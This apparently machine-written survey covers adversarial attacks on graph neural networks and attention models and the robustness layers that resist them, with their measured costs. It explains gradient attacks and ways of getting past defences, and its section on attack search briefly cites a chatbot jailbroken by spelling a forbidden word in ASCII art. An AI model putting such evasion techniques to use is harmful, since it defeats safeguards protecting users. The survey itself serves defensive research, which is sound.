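# Adversarial robustness layers for graph and attention models: which attacks they stop and what they cost

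## Graph and attention models, the attacks on them, and how a defence is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone changes its input to make it err. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes stickers that make a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. A *robustness layer* is a defence that developers add before, inside or around a model to limit this harm, usually without rebuilding it.

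Researchers have tried such layers on two families of model. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked things, such as bank accounts connected by payments. Attention-based models, most of them transformers, process a series of *tokens*, which are pieces of words in a language model and small squares of a picture in a vision model. Both families compute their results by averaging over many inputs, so an attacker who controls one input controls part of the average.

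### What a graph neural network computes

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, a common test case, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each node has a list of numbers, its *features*, which might record the words that occur in the paper. The usual task is to predict the subjects of unlabelled papers. An *adjacency matrix* $A$ stores the edges in a square table with one row and one column per node, where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Inserting a false citation changes a 0 in this matrix to a 1.

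The network then runs several rounds of *message passing*. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, breaks a round into three operations: compute a message from each neighbour's current numbers, combine the messages with a function that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and update the node's own numbers with the result. In the graph convolutional network, or GCN, the most widely used design, a round comes down to

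$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\; h_u W\Big)$$

Here $h_u$ is the current list of numbers at node $u$, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$, $W$ is a matrix the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. If all the nodes involved have the same number of neighbours $d$, every weight equals $1/(d+1)$ and the sum is a plain average. Otherwise it is a weighted average, though the weights need not add up to $1$.

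After two rounds of message passing, a node's prediction depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after three it also depends on nodes three steps away. A false edge can therefore harm predictions for nodes some distance from where the attacker added it.

### What attention computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Each token yields three vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The model compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

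$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The fraction on the right is the *softmax* function, which makes all weights positive and makes them add up to one, so the output is a weighted average. Attention compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many. This growth matters for any defence that adds computation to attention.

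A transformer is exactly a message-passing network on a graph in which an edge joins every pair of tokens. Joshi (2025) describes it this way in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states this as a theorem for a standard encoder layer. Graph attention networks also compute softmax weights, but only over a node's neighbours in the input graph.

An attacker can influence a node in a graph only through a path of edges to it, and may have to create that path. In a transformer encoder the path already exists, because every token contributes to every output.

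### Why one bad input can move an average

If a node and its three neighbours all have the value 1, their mean is 1. Adding a false edge to a node with the value 101 raises the mean to 21, while the median stays at 1. If the original node had 99 neighbours with the value 1, the same false edge would raise the mean only to about 2, which is one reason nodes with few neighbours are easier targets.

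Statisticians measure this weakness by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad values that can push a result arbitrarily far from the truth. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) applies this measure to message passing. Adding one bad neighbour is enough to break down a mean over $n$ neighbours, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$. The best possible breakdown point is 0.5, since beyond that the bad values outnumber the good ones. Real features usually have a limited range, which limits the harm from one false edge. But an attacker can add several, and errors accumulate from layer to layer.

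According to Bahi, learned attention weights let a graph model discount neighbours that would corrupt its result. But they can also help an attacker, whose token supplies its own key and so influences its own weight. If nine tokens score 0 and one scores 5, the softmax gives that one 94 per cent of the total weight, compared with 10 per cent under an equal split. The attacker cannot set the score directly, because the trained model determines how a token turns into a key, but can search for tokens that score high.

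An attack can also spread small changes over the whole input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that in a linear model these changes add up. If an input has $n$ numbers, the average size of a weight is $m$, and the attacker moves each number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With $\epsilon$ and $m$ both at 0.01, each number contributes only 0.0001, but the output shifts by about 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model that handles noise well may still fail under attack.

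### The classes of attack

The *perturbation budget* is the most that an attacker may change. For images it is commonly a limit on how far any pixel may move. For graphs, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, add up all changes to features and edges and require that the total stay within $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u,i} |X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

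where $X$ is the table of node features and the primes mark the altered graph. No robustness figure means anything without its budget, because with an unlimited one an attacker can defeat any classifier.

An *evasion attack* changes the input of a model already in use. A *poisoning attack* changes the data before the model trains on it. The same change can have different effects in the two settings. On Cora, a small citation network, Ngo and colleagues allowed the attack Nettack one change per target. An undefended GCN misclassified 29.6 per cent of its targets under evasion and 33.5 per cent under poisoning.

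Attacks also differ in their aim. Some attack a single node or picture, while others try to lower accuracy across the whole test set. The word "targeted" causes confusion because graph researchers use it to mean that the attacker has picked particular nodes, while image researchers use it to mean that the attacker has picked the wrong answer the model should give.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its parameters. *Gray-box* attacks cover everything in between; in the version that Ngo and colleagues use, the attacker has the training data and labels and trains a stand-in model on them. A *transfer attack* is computed on one model and then applied to another.

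| Attack class | What changes, and the usual budget | Evasion or poisoning | One target or whole test set | Usual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge changes | Links added or removed; number of edges | Both | Both | Gray-box through a stand-in model, or white-box |
| Node-feature changes | Attributes of existing nodes; number or size of edits | Both | Both | Gray-box or white-box |
| Node injection | New nodes with links and features of the attacker's choice; number of nodes and of links per node | Both | Both | Black-, gray- or white-box |
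| Small pixel changes | Every pixel, slightly; largest shift per pixel | Mostly evasion | Usually one image; a "universal" pattern works on most images | White-box through gradients, black-box through queries or transfer |
| Image patches | One small region, without limit on its content; area of the patch | Evasion; poisoning if the patch is a trigger planted in training | One image, or one patch for many images | White-box, often followed by transfer |
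| Word substitutions | Words swapped for others of similar meaning; number of words | Mostly evasion | Usually one text | Black-box through queries, or white-box |
| Adversarial prompts | The wording of a request, or text added to it; length of the addition, often without limit | Evasion | One request, or a reusable string for many | Black-box by trial and error, white-box through gradients |

Every class in the table can have an *adaptive* version, in which the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. NIST counts this as a form of white-box attack, but an attack computed with full access to a model may not be adaptive. For example, a tester may compute an attack on an undefended model, using full access to it, and then run the result against the defended model. This is a transfer attack, and it provides little evidence of what an attacker who studied the defence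 could do.

A defence's measured accuracy can depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It kept 64 per cent accuracy against black-box and transfer attacks, and 46 per cent against the strongest attacks with full access to the model.

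### How an attack finds its change: FGSM and projected gradient descent

Training a network means computing a *loss*, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and change the input to increase the loss. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each number in the input.

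The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, model parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$, the altered input is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. With a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it made one early network misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered handwritten digits.

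Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the input to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For example, a pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value is set back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

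Graphs and text make the attacker's task harder because edges and words can't be changed by fractions. Graph attacks commonly let the entries of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1, follow the gradient, and round the result to whole edges. The search space is also large, since a graph with 10,000 nodes has about 50 million possible edges. Altered text must also keep its meaning, though it can do so in an unusual form. NIST cites a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the attacker drew the word as ASCII art.

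### Where a defence can sit

A defence *before the model* cleans the input. It may remove suspicious edges from a graph, smooth away noise in a picture, or screen a prompt. This kind is the easiest to install because the model doesn't change.

A defence inside the layers changes how the model combines its inputs. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) replaced the average in message passing with the Soft Medoid, which stays close to the most central of a node's inputs and has the ideal breakdown point of 0.5. They reported that it improved robustness to edge changes by a factor of 3 on one citation network and 5.5 on another.

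A defence *around repeated runs* feeds the model many altered copies of the same input and combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each copy, is the best-known example.

In *adversarial training*, developers generate attacked inputs as the model trains and teach it to classify them correctly. The protection is therefore in the model's own parameters rather than in any of these places. Adversarial training is still the natural alternative to any robustness layer, since developers who can retrain the model may not need one.

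### Measuring accuracy with and without an attack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of untouched inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, usually counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80, clean accuracy is 80 per cent, accuracy under attack is 60 per cent, and attack success rate is 25 per cent. Subtracting the success rate from 100 per cent gives 75 per cent, which is neither of the two accuracies.

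Success rates also depend on which inputs the tester picks. Ngo and colleagues point out that graph researchers have tended to choose too few nodes with many neighbours, which makes attacks look stronger than they are because such nodes resist attack better. Their tests include ten of the best-connected nodes among fifty targets.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a *certificate*, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. The two bounds can be very close. One classifier of handwritten digits has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent within its budget, and a strong set of attacks reduced its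 accuracy to 93.96 per cent. Most models have no certificate of useful size, which leaves only the upper bound, and how informative that is depends entirely on how hard the testers tried to break the model.

### Why an input must survive every attack

Testers commonly run several attacks, and they should count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Averaging the results across attacks is misleading because a real attacker can try them all and needs only one to work.

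Consider 100 inputs and three attacks. After attack A the model still has 70 right, after B 65, after C 60. It is tempting to report 60 per cent, the worst of the three. But the attacks may succeed on different inputs, as here:

| Attacks that succeed | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | 5 |
| C only | 10 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 15 |

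Only 45 inputs survive all three attacks, so accuracy under attack is 45 per cent. A tester could not have worked this out from the separate results of 70, 65 and 60, because anywhere from 0 to 60 inputs could survive all three, depending on how many of the same inputs the attacks defeat. The tester therefore has to record the outcome of each attack on each input.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test suite for image classifiers, AutoAttack, on this rule. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

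- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random, keeps what helps, and needs no gradient at all.

The self-adjusting search begins with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. This removes a common source of inflated results, in which a tester unknowingly weakens the attack by picking a poor step size.

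Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. One model's reported accuracy under attack was 52.4 per cent. Its measured accuracy was 40.0, 32.3, 79.3 and 20.4 per cent under the four attacks separately, and 18.5 per cent under all four together.

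AutoAttack became the common robustness test for images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, and it should remain one because its attacks are not tailored to the particular defence. They also assume inputs that can change by small amounts, so the suite does not carry over directly to edges or words, although the counting rule does.

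### Gradient masking

Another model in the same study kept 89.5 per cent accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0 per cent under another. Results like this usually indicate *gradient masking*, in which the defence makes the gradient an unreliable guide for the attack but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

It can happen through nothing more than scale. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Multiply all scores by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but the model's stated confidence rises to practically 100 per cent, and the gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient stands still. For this reason the second search in AutoAttack uses a ratio of score differences:

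$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10 for the correct class and 8 and 5 for the next two, the ratio is −0.4, and it remains −0.4 after multiplication by 1,000. Croce and Hein tested one classifier whose clean accuracy was 81.3 per cent. The attack with the ordinary loss left it at 79.7, and the one with the ratio at 41.2.

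Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to three design choices and found an attack that works against each. Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient, such as a filter in front of the model. The attacker runs the filter normally but ignores it when computing the gradient, which works because a good filter changes its input only a little. Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws. Still others pass the input through a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes, so the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain. Of nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely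 and one partially.

Filters and randomness are exactly what defences before the model and around repeated runs consist of, so those are the places where a tester should suspect masking first. Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
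- Random guessing finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the result is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking show none of the usual signs. Testing the defence with an adaptive attack that takes its mechanism into account remains more convincing.

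### What a defence costs

*Overhead* is the extra running time, memory, training and errors on clean inputs that a defence adds. The extra running time applies to every prediction, so a defence that averages over 100 noisy copies of an input needs about 100 times the computation of a single run each time. Running the copies one after another may barely increase memory use, while running them all at once saves time but needs far more memory.

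Developers do the extra computation for training only once, or each time they update the model. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training, because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The trained model answers as fast as before if its size is unchanged, but it may have to be bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs alone, and a bigger network is slower on every input.

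Another drawback is the loss of clean accuracy, which NIST regards as an inherent trade-off with robustness. Even a small loss can cause many errors, because the great majority of inputs are normally clean. If a service handles 10,000 clean inputs for each one that an attacker has altered, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points causes about 200 additional errors for every attack it could stop. That may be acceptable if the attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would mislabel a holiday photograph.

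These drawbacks have no common unit and affect different people, so a single "efficiency" score hides what a buyer needs to know. A hospital with few cases a day might accept a hundredfold slowdown but no loss of clean accuracy, while a payment network that must answer within milliseconds might well accept some loss of accuracy but not the slowdown. Each figure should also be compared with a baseline of the same model on the same hardware without the defence, since almost any addition can seem small if the original model is slow.

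## Removing or down-weighting suspicious edges in a graph

A false edge distorts a node's average by adding a value that doesn't belong there, so a defender can limit the harm by deleting false edges or giving them less weight. To do this, the defender needs a way to tell false edges from real ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found one by examining four attacks on citation networks. The attacks added edges more often than they removed them, and the new edges tended to join the target to nodes with different features and labels. An attacker has good reason to pick such nodes, since a neighbour that resembles the target hardly changes the target's average.

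Genuine edges, by contrast, tend to link similar nodes. Papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, and friends often share interests. Researchers call this tendency *homophily*, and most of the defences below depend on it.

### Deleting edges before training

Jaccard-GCN, the filter that Wu and colleagues built on their observation, compares the features of the two nodes at the ends of every edge. It suits features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a given word. The similarity of nodes $u$ and $v$ is

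$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers contain, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ are the numbers that only one of them contains. If one paper has 20 of the listed words, the other has 15, and they share 5, the similarity is 5/(15 + 10 + 5), or about 0.17. The filter deletes edges with low similarity, and an ordinary GCN then trains on the rest. Wu and colleagues set the threshold as low as it can go and removed only edges with a similarity of 0, those between papers without a single word in common.

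One of their examples is node 200, which had three neighbours in the citation network Cora-ML. Nettack removed its edge to node 1582, with which it had a similarity of 0.113, and added edges to nodes 1762 and 350, with which it shared no words. The filter deletes both false edges but can't restore the real one, because it only removes edges.

Wu and colleagues ran the four attacks on 40 nodes in each of two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and retrained the model on every altered graph. On Cora-ML, the undefended GCN classified at most 2.5 per cent of the attacked nodes correctly, and the filter raised this to between 60 per cent (against Nettack) and 77.5 per cent. On Citeseer, accuracy rose from at most 5 per cent to between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.9 to 80.7 per cent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 per cent on Citeseer, though these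 averages leave out the least accurate training runs. The filter added 7.52 seconds to training on one network and 3.79 seconds on the other, in unoptimised code.

None of the four attacks was designed with the filter in mind, and a threshold of zero is easy to pass because one shared word is enough. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks get past the filter by using false edges with a similarity above zero.

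SVD-GCN, which Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores the features and works on the adjacency matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad A_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The *singular value* $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. The defence keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns and trains the GCN on the resulting low-rank matrix $A_k$.

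A false edge might end up in the discarded part because dense groups dominate a graph's strong patterns, while stray links between groups contribute mainly to the weak ones. For example, twenty papers that all cite one another, each counted as linked to itself, form a block of ones whose only nonzero singular value is 20. A lone edge between two otherwise unconnected papers has singular values of only 1. The contrast is less neat in real graphs, where patterns overlap. Nettack adds such stray links, and *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports that Entezari and colleagues observed its changes among the low singular values. In *GNNGuard* (2020), Zhang and Zitnik add that the method suits attacks that add many false edges to one node, but they consider it less versatile because its design follows Nettack so closely.

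A genuine citation between two distant fields is also a weak pattern, so the defence discards useful information along with the attack. Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, measured this on Cora, where SVD-GCN lowered clean accuracy by about five points, from 83.6 to 78.4 per cent. They also tested it against Metattack, a poisoning attack that spreads its changes over the graph to lower accuracy on all nodes. With changes amounting to 20 per cent of the edges, SVD-GCN raised accuracy by less than three points, from 58.7 to 61.5 per cent.

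### Weighting neighbours inside each layer

A preprocessing filter evaluates each edge once, from the raw data. GNNGuard re-evaluates edges in every layer, using the node representations the network has computed so far. In layer $k$, it takes four steps.

1. It computes the cosine similarity of each pair of linked nodes, $s_{uv} = h_u \cdot h_v / (\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert)$, which is 1 if their feature lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
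2. It turns the similarities around node $u$ into weights. If $n$ neighbours have a nonzero similarity, the node itself gets $\alpha_{uu} = 1/(n+1)$, and each neighbour gets a share of the rest in proportion to its similarity:
$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$
3. It prunes. A small learned function takes the edge's weight as seen from each end, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, and returns a number between 0 and 1. If this number is below a threshold that the user sets, the weight becomes 0. Call the result $\hat\alpha_{uv}$.
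4. It mixes the result with the weight from the previous layer, $\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}$, where the network learns $\beta$ in training.

The layer multiplies each neighbour's message by $\omega_{uv}$ and then combines the messages as usual. Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.04, and the node's own weight is 0.25, so the third neighbour has little influence even before pruning. The memory in step 4 makes the weights change gradually between layers, since abrupt changes can make training unstable. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an edge that had a weight of 0.30 in one layer still keeps 0.15 if the next layer prunes it.

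Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against poisoning attacks. In the hardest test, Nettack attacked 40 target nodes and could change as many edges at each node as it had neighbours. On Cora, the undefended GCN then classified 25.0 per cent of the targets correctly. GNNGuard raised this to 70.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for Jaccard-GCN and 47.5 per cent for SVD-GCN. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with about 170,000 nodes, GNNGuard raised accuracy from 23.5 to 42.5 per cent. Pruning contributed more to this gain than memory did. Accuracy was 35.0 per cent without pruning and 40.5 per cent without memory.

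In Zhang and Zitnik's tests on chosen target nodes, GNNGuard left a good part of the damage unrepaired. They say it restores accuracy to about its level before the attack, which they give as 82.6 per cent on Cora, but they had picked 40 targets that the model classified correctly, so accuracy on these nodes started close to 100 per cent. Against Metattack, GNNGuard helped more as the attack changed more edges. It raised accuracy on Cora only from 77.1 to 77.6 per cent when 5 per cent of edges were changed, but from 53.1 to 72.9 per cent when 25 per cent were. Zhang and Zitnik found almost no loss of accuracy on clean graphs, but *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 83.7 to 78.9 per cent on clean Cora.

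The Soft Median asks something different about a neighbour: whether it is an outlier among all the values that reach the node. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, designed it as a cheaper successor to the Soft Medoid, and it replaces the average in message passing in three steps. For each of the $d$ features, it takes the median over the node and its neighbours, which gives a central point $\bar{x}$. It measures the distance $c_u = \lVert h_u - \bar{x}\rVert$ of every input from this point. Then it forms a weighted average in which distant inputs count for less:

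$$\text{output} = \sum_u s_u h_u, \qquad s_u = \frac{\exp\!\big(-c_u/(T\sqrt{d})\big)}{\sum_w \exp\!\big(-c_w/(T\sqrt{d})\big)}$$

In a GCN, the layer also multiplies these weights by the usual edge weights and rescales them. The constant $T$ controls how strict the defence is. With a very large $T$, all the weights are equal and the layer returns the plain mean, while with a very small $T$ it selects the input nearest the median.

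In the earlier example, where four inputs had the value 1 and a false neighbour had 101, the mean was 21. With $T = 1$, the Soft Median is 1 to many decimal places, because the false value is 100 away from the median and so has almost no weight. An outlier within the normal range of the features is harder to detect. If the false neighbour has the value 0, the mean is 0.8 and the Soft Median with $T = 1$ is 0.92. Lowering $T$ to 0.2 raises the Soft Median to 0.998, but it also gives little weight to genuine neighbours with unusual features.

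The median resists false values only while genuine ones outnumber them. A node with $d$ neighbours has $d+1$ genuine values, including its own. An attacker who adds $d$ false edges, the maximum allowed in Zhang and Zitnik's Nettack test, is one edge short of a tie. A paper with two citations is therefore still an easy target, whatever average the model uses.

Geisler and colleagues tested the Soft Median against edge changes by attackers with full knowledge of the model, and found that it was about as robust as the Soft Medoid and used much less memory. For a node with 1,000 neighbours, the Soft Medoid computes the distance between every pair of inputs, about 500,000 in total, while the Soft Median computes 1,000 distances. The lower memory use let them defend a graph of 111 million nodes, while earlier studies had treated Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 nodes, as large.

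### Learning or computing which edges do harm

An attacker who knows that a defence looks for edges between dissimilar nodes can connect similar ones instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* that a defence should not depend on any single property chosen by hand in advance. Their method, GOOD-AT, learns from examples what false edges look like. It treats them as *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different source than the edges of the clean graph.

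GOOD-AT trains an ordinary GCN on the clean graph and freezes it. It then attacks this GCN several times with projected gradient descent, which picks somewhat different edges each time because its last step is random. For each attacked graph, it trains a small neural network to distinguish the attack's edges from the original ones. The detector's inputs are the raw features of both end nodes and the numbers the GCN computed for them. When the model is in use, GOOD-AT deletes an edge if any detector flags it, and the frozen GCN classifies the nodes of the cleaned graph.

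Deleting an edge whenever at least one detector flags it catches more false edges, but it also removes more genuine ones. If each of ten detectors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the genuine edges, and their errors were independent, the ensemble would delete almost 10 per cent of the genuine edges. In practice the detectors train on the same clean edges and probably share many errors, which would keep the loss lower.

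In tests on more than 25,000 attacked graphs, GOOD-AT outperformed the defences that Li and colleagues compared it with. They also attacked it adaptively, which few designers of graph defences had done. One attack used only edges that the detectors missed, and another added the detectors' output to the quantity it minimised. Both got past the detectors more often, but they barely harmed even an undefended GCN. Li and colleagues see a general trade-off in which edges that differ more from genuine ones do more damage but are easier to detect. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from attacks they designed themselves, and a different search might find edges that are both harmful and hard to detect.

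GOOD-AT also needs a clean graph to start from, so it works only against evasion. Against poisoning, Li and colleagues use another method, based on the fact that gradient attacks place nearly all their changes around the training nodes. The defence trains on the test nodes instead, using labels guessed from their features, and removes the edges between training and test nodes. They concede that an attacker can bypass the defence by adding false edges between test nodes, although doing so weakens the attack.

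KCES, the method of Jia and colleagues, needs neither a clean graph nor any training. It scores an edge by how much its removal changes a measure of how hard the graph is to learn. To compute this measure, KCES averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN would, and scales the result $\tilde{x}_i$ to length 1. It then fills a table $H$ with one entry for each pair of nodes:

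$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i\cdot\tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i\cdot\tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $y$ holds their labels. KCES estimates the labels by clustering the nodes, so it doesn't need the true ones. Graph kernel complexity (GKC) is large when nodes with similar averaged features have different labels. For example, if two nodes have averaged features with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the two classes are labeled 1 and −1, GKC is about 2.3 when the nodes share a class and about 17.5 when they don't. A false edge that blends features from two classes creates many pairs of nodes with similar features but different labels.

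KCES scores each edge by $|\text{GKC} - \text{GKC}_{-(i,j)}|$, the size of the change in GKC when that edge is removed. It then deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores. This share was 25 per cent on Cora and 75 per cent on Pubmed.

Jia and colleagues derive a bound on a model's error from GKC, but the bound supports the deletion rule less than they suggest. Because the score is an absolute value, an edge whose removal would make the graph much harder to learn also scores high, and KCES would delete it too. Their observations support the rule better. On clean graphs nearly all scores were close to zero, and Metattack added a long tail of high scores. Deleting high-scoring edges also kept accuracy higher than deleting edges at random.

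In tests on five graphs with five poisoning methods, KCES had higher accuracy than ProGNN, SVD-GCN, Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard in 24 of the 25 combinations. The methods included Nettack, Metattack and random changes, and none was adaptive. With a Metattack budget of 25 per cent of the edges, accuracy on Cora was 53.1 per cent without a defence, 63.4 with ProGNN, 70.8 with GNNGuard, 75.3 with Jaccard-GCN and 83.0 with KCES. On Pubmed, KCES raised accuracy from 46.1 to 86.5 per cent.

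The Pubmed result is also less remarkable than it looks, because a network that ignored the edges reached about 84 per cent accuracy there in Aslan and colleagues' tests. A defence that deletes three quarters of the edges therefore loses little accuracy on this graph, and much of its success may come from the features. The Cora result is stronger evidence, because features alone gave only about 63 per cent.

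### Falling back on the features

β-GNN makes deliberate use of this fallback. It trains a graph neural network alongside a *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, a plain network that sees only a node's own features, and it mixes their outputs:

$$\hat{y} = \beta\,\hat{y}_{\text{GNN}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}_{\text{MLP}}$$

The model learns $\beta$ during training. If false edges make the graph network unreliable, $\beta$ should fall and the MLP should take over. The method deletes no edges, so it can't damage a clean graph the way a filter can.

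Aslan and colleagues tested β-GNN against Nettack and Metattack, both used as poisoning attacks. With five edge changes per target, a GCN classified 52.8 per cent of its targets correctly on Cora, and β-GNN raised this to 64.0. On Pubmed it raised accuracy from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent, the largest increase in the study. But the MLP alone classified 85.8 per cent of those Pubmed targets correctly, so under a strong attack the mixture did slightly worse than the MLP, which ignores the graph.

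The choice of base model also affects the comparison with other defences. Under Metattack at 20 per cent of Cora's edges, β-GNN built on the same GCN as Jaccard-GCN reached 68.6 per cent, 5.5 points below Jaccard-GCN's 74.1. With a stronger graph network, β-GNN reached 74.8 per cent.

Aslan and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ could also help detect attacks, since in most of their tests it changed differently during training on clean and attacked graphs. However, a user would need a clean version of the graph to know which curve is normal, and with one type of model the curves didn't separate. $\beta$ is also fixed once training ends, so it can't change in response to an evasion attack on a model already in use.

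*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a newer way of building graph models, in which developers train one large model on plentiful data and then freeze it. To adapt it to a new task, they learn only a *graph prompt*, a list of numbers added to the node features. This takes few labelled examples, but false edges in the new task's graph can spoil the prompt. Song, Li and colleagues found that, with five labelled examples per class on Cora, the accuracy of a common prompt method fell from 66.7 to 38.8 per cent when Metattack changed 25 per cent of the edges.

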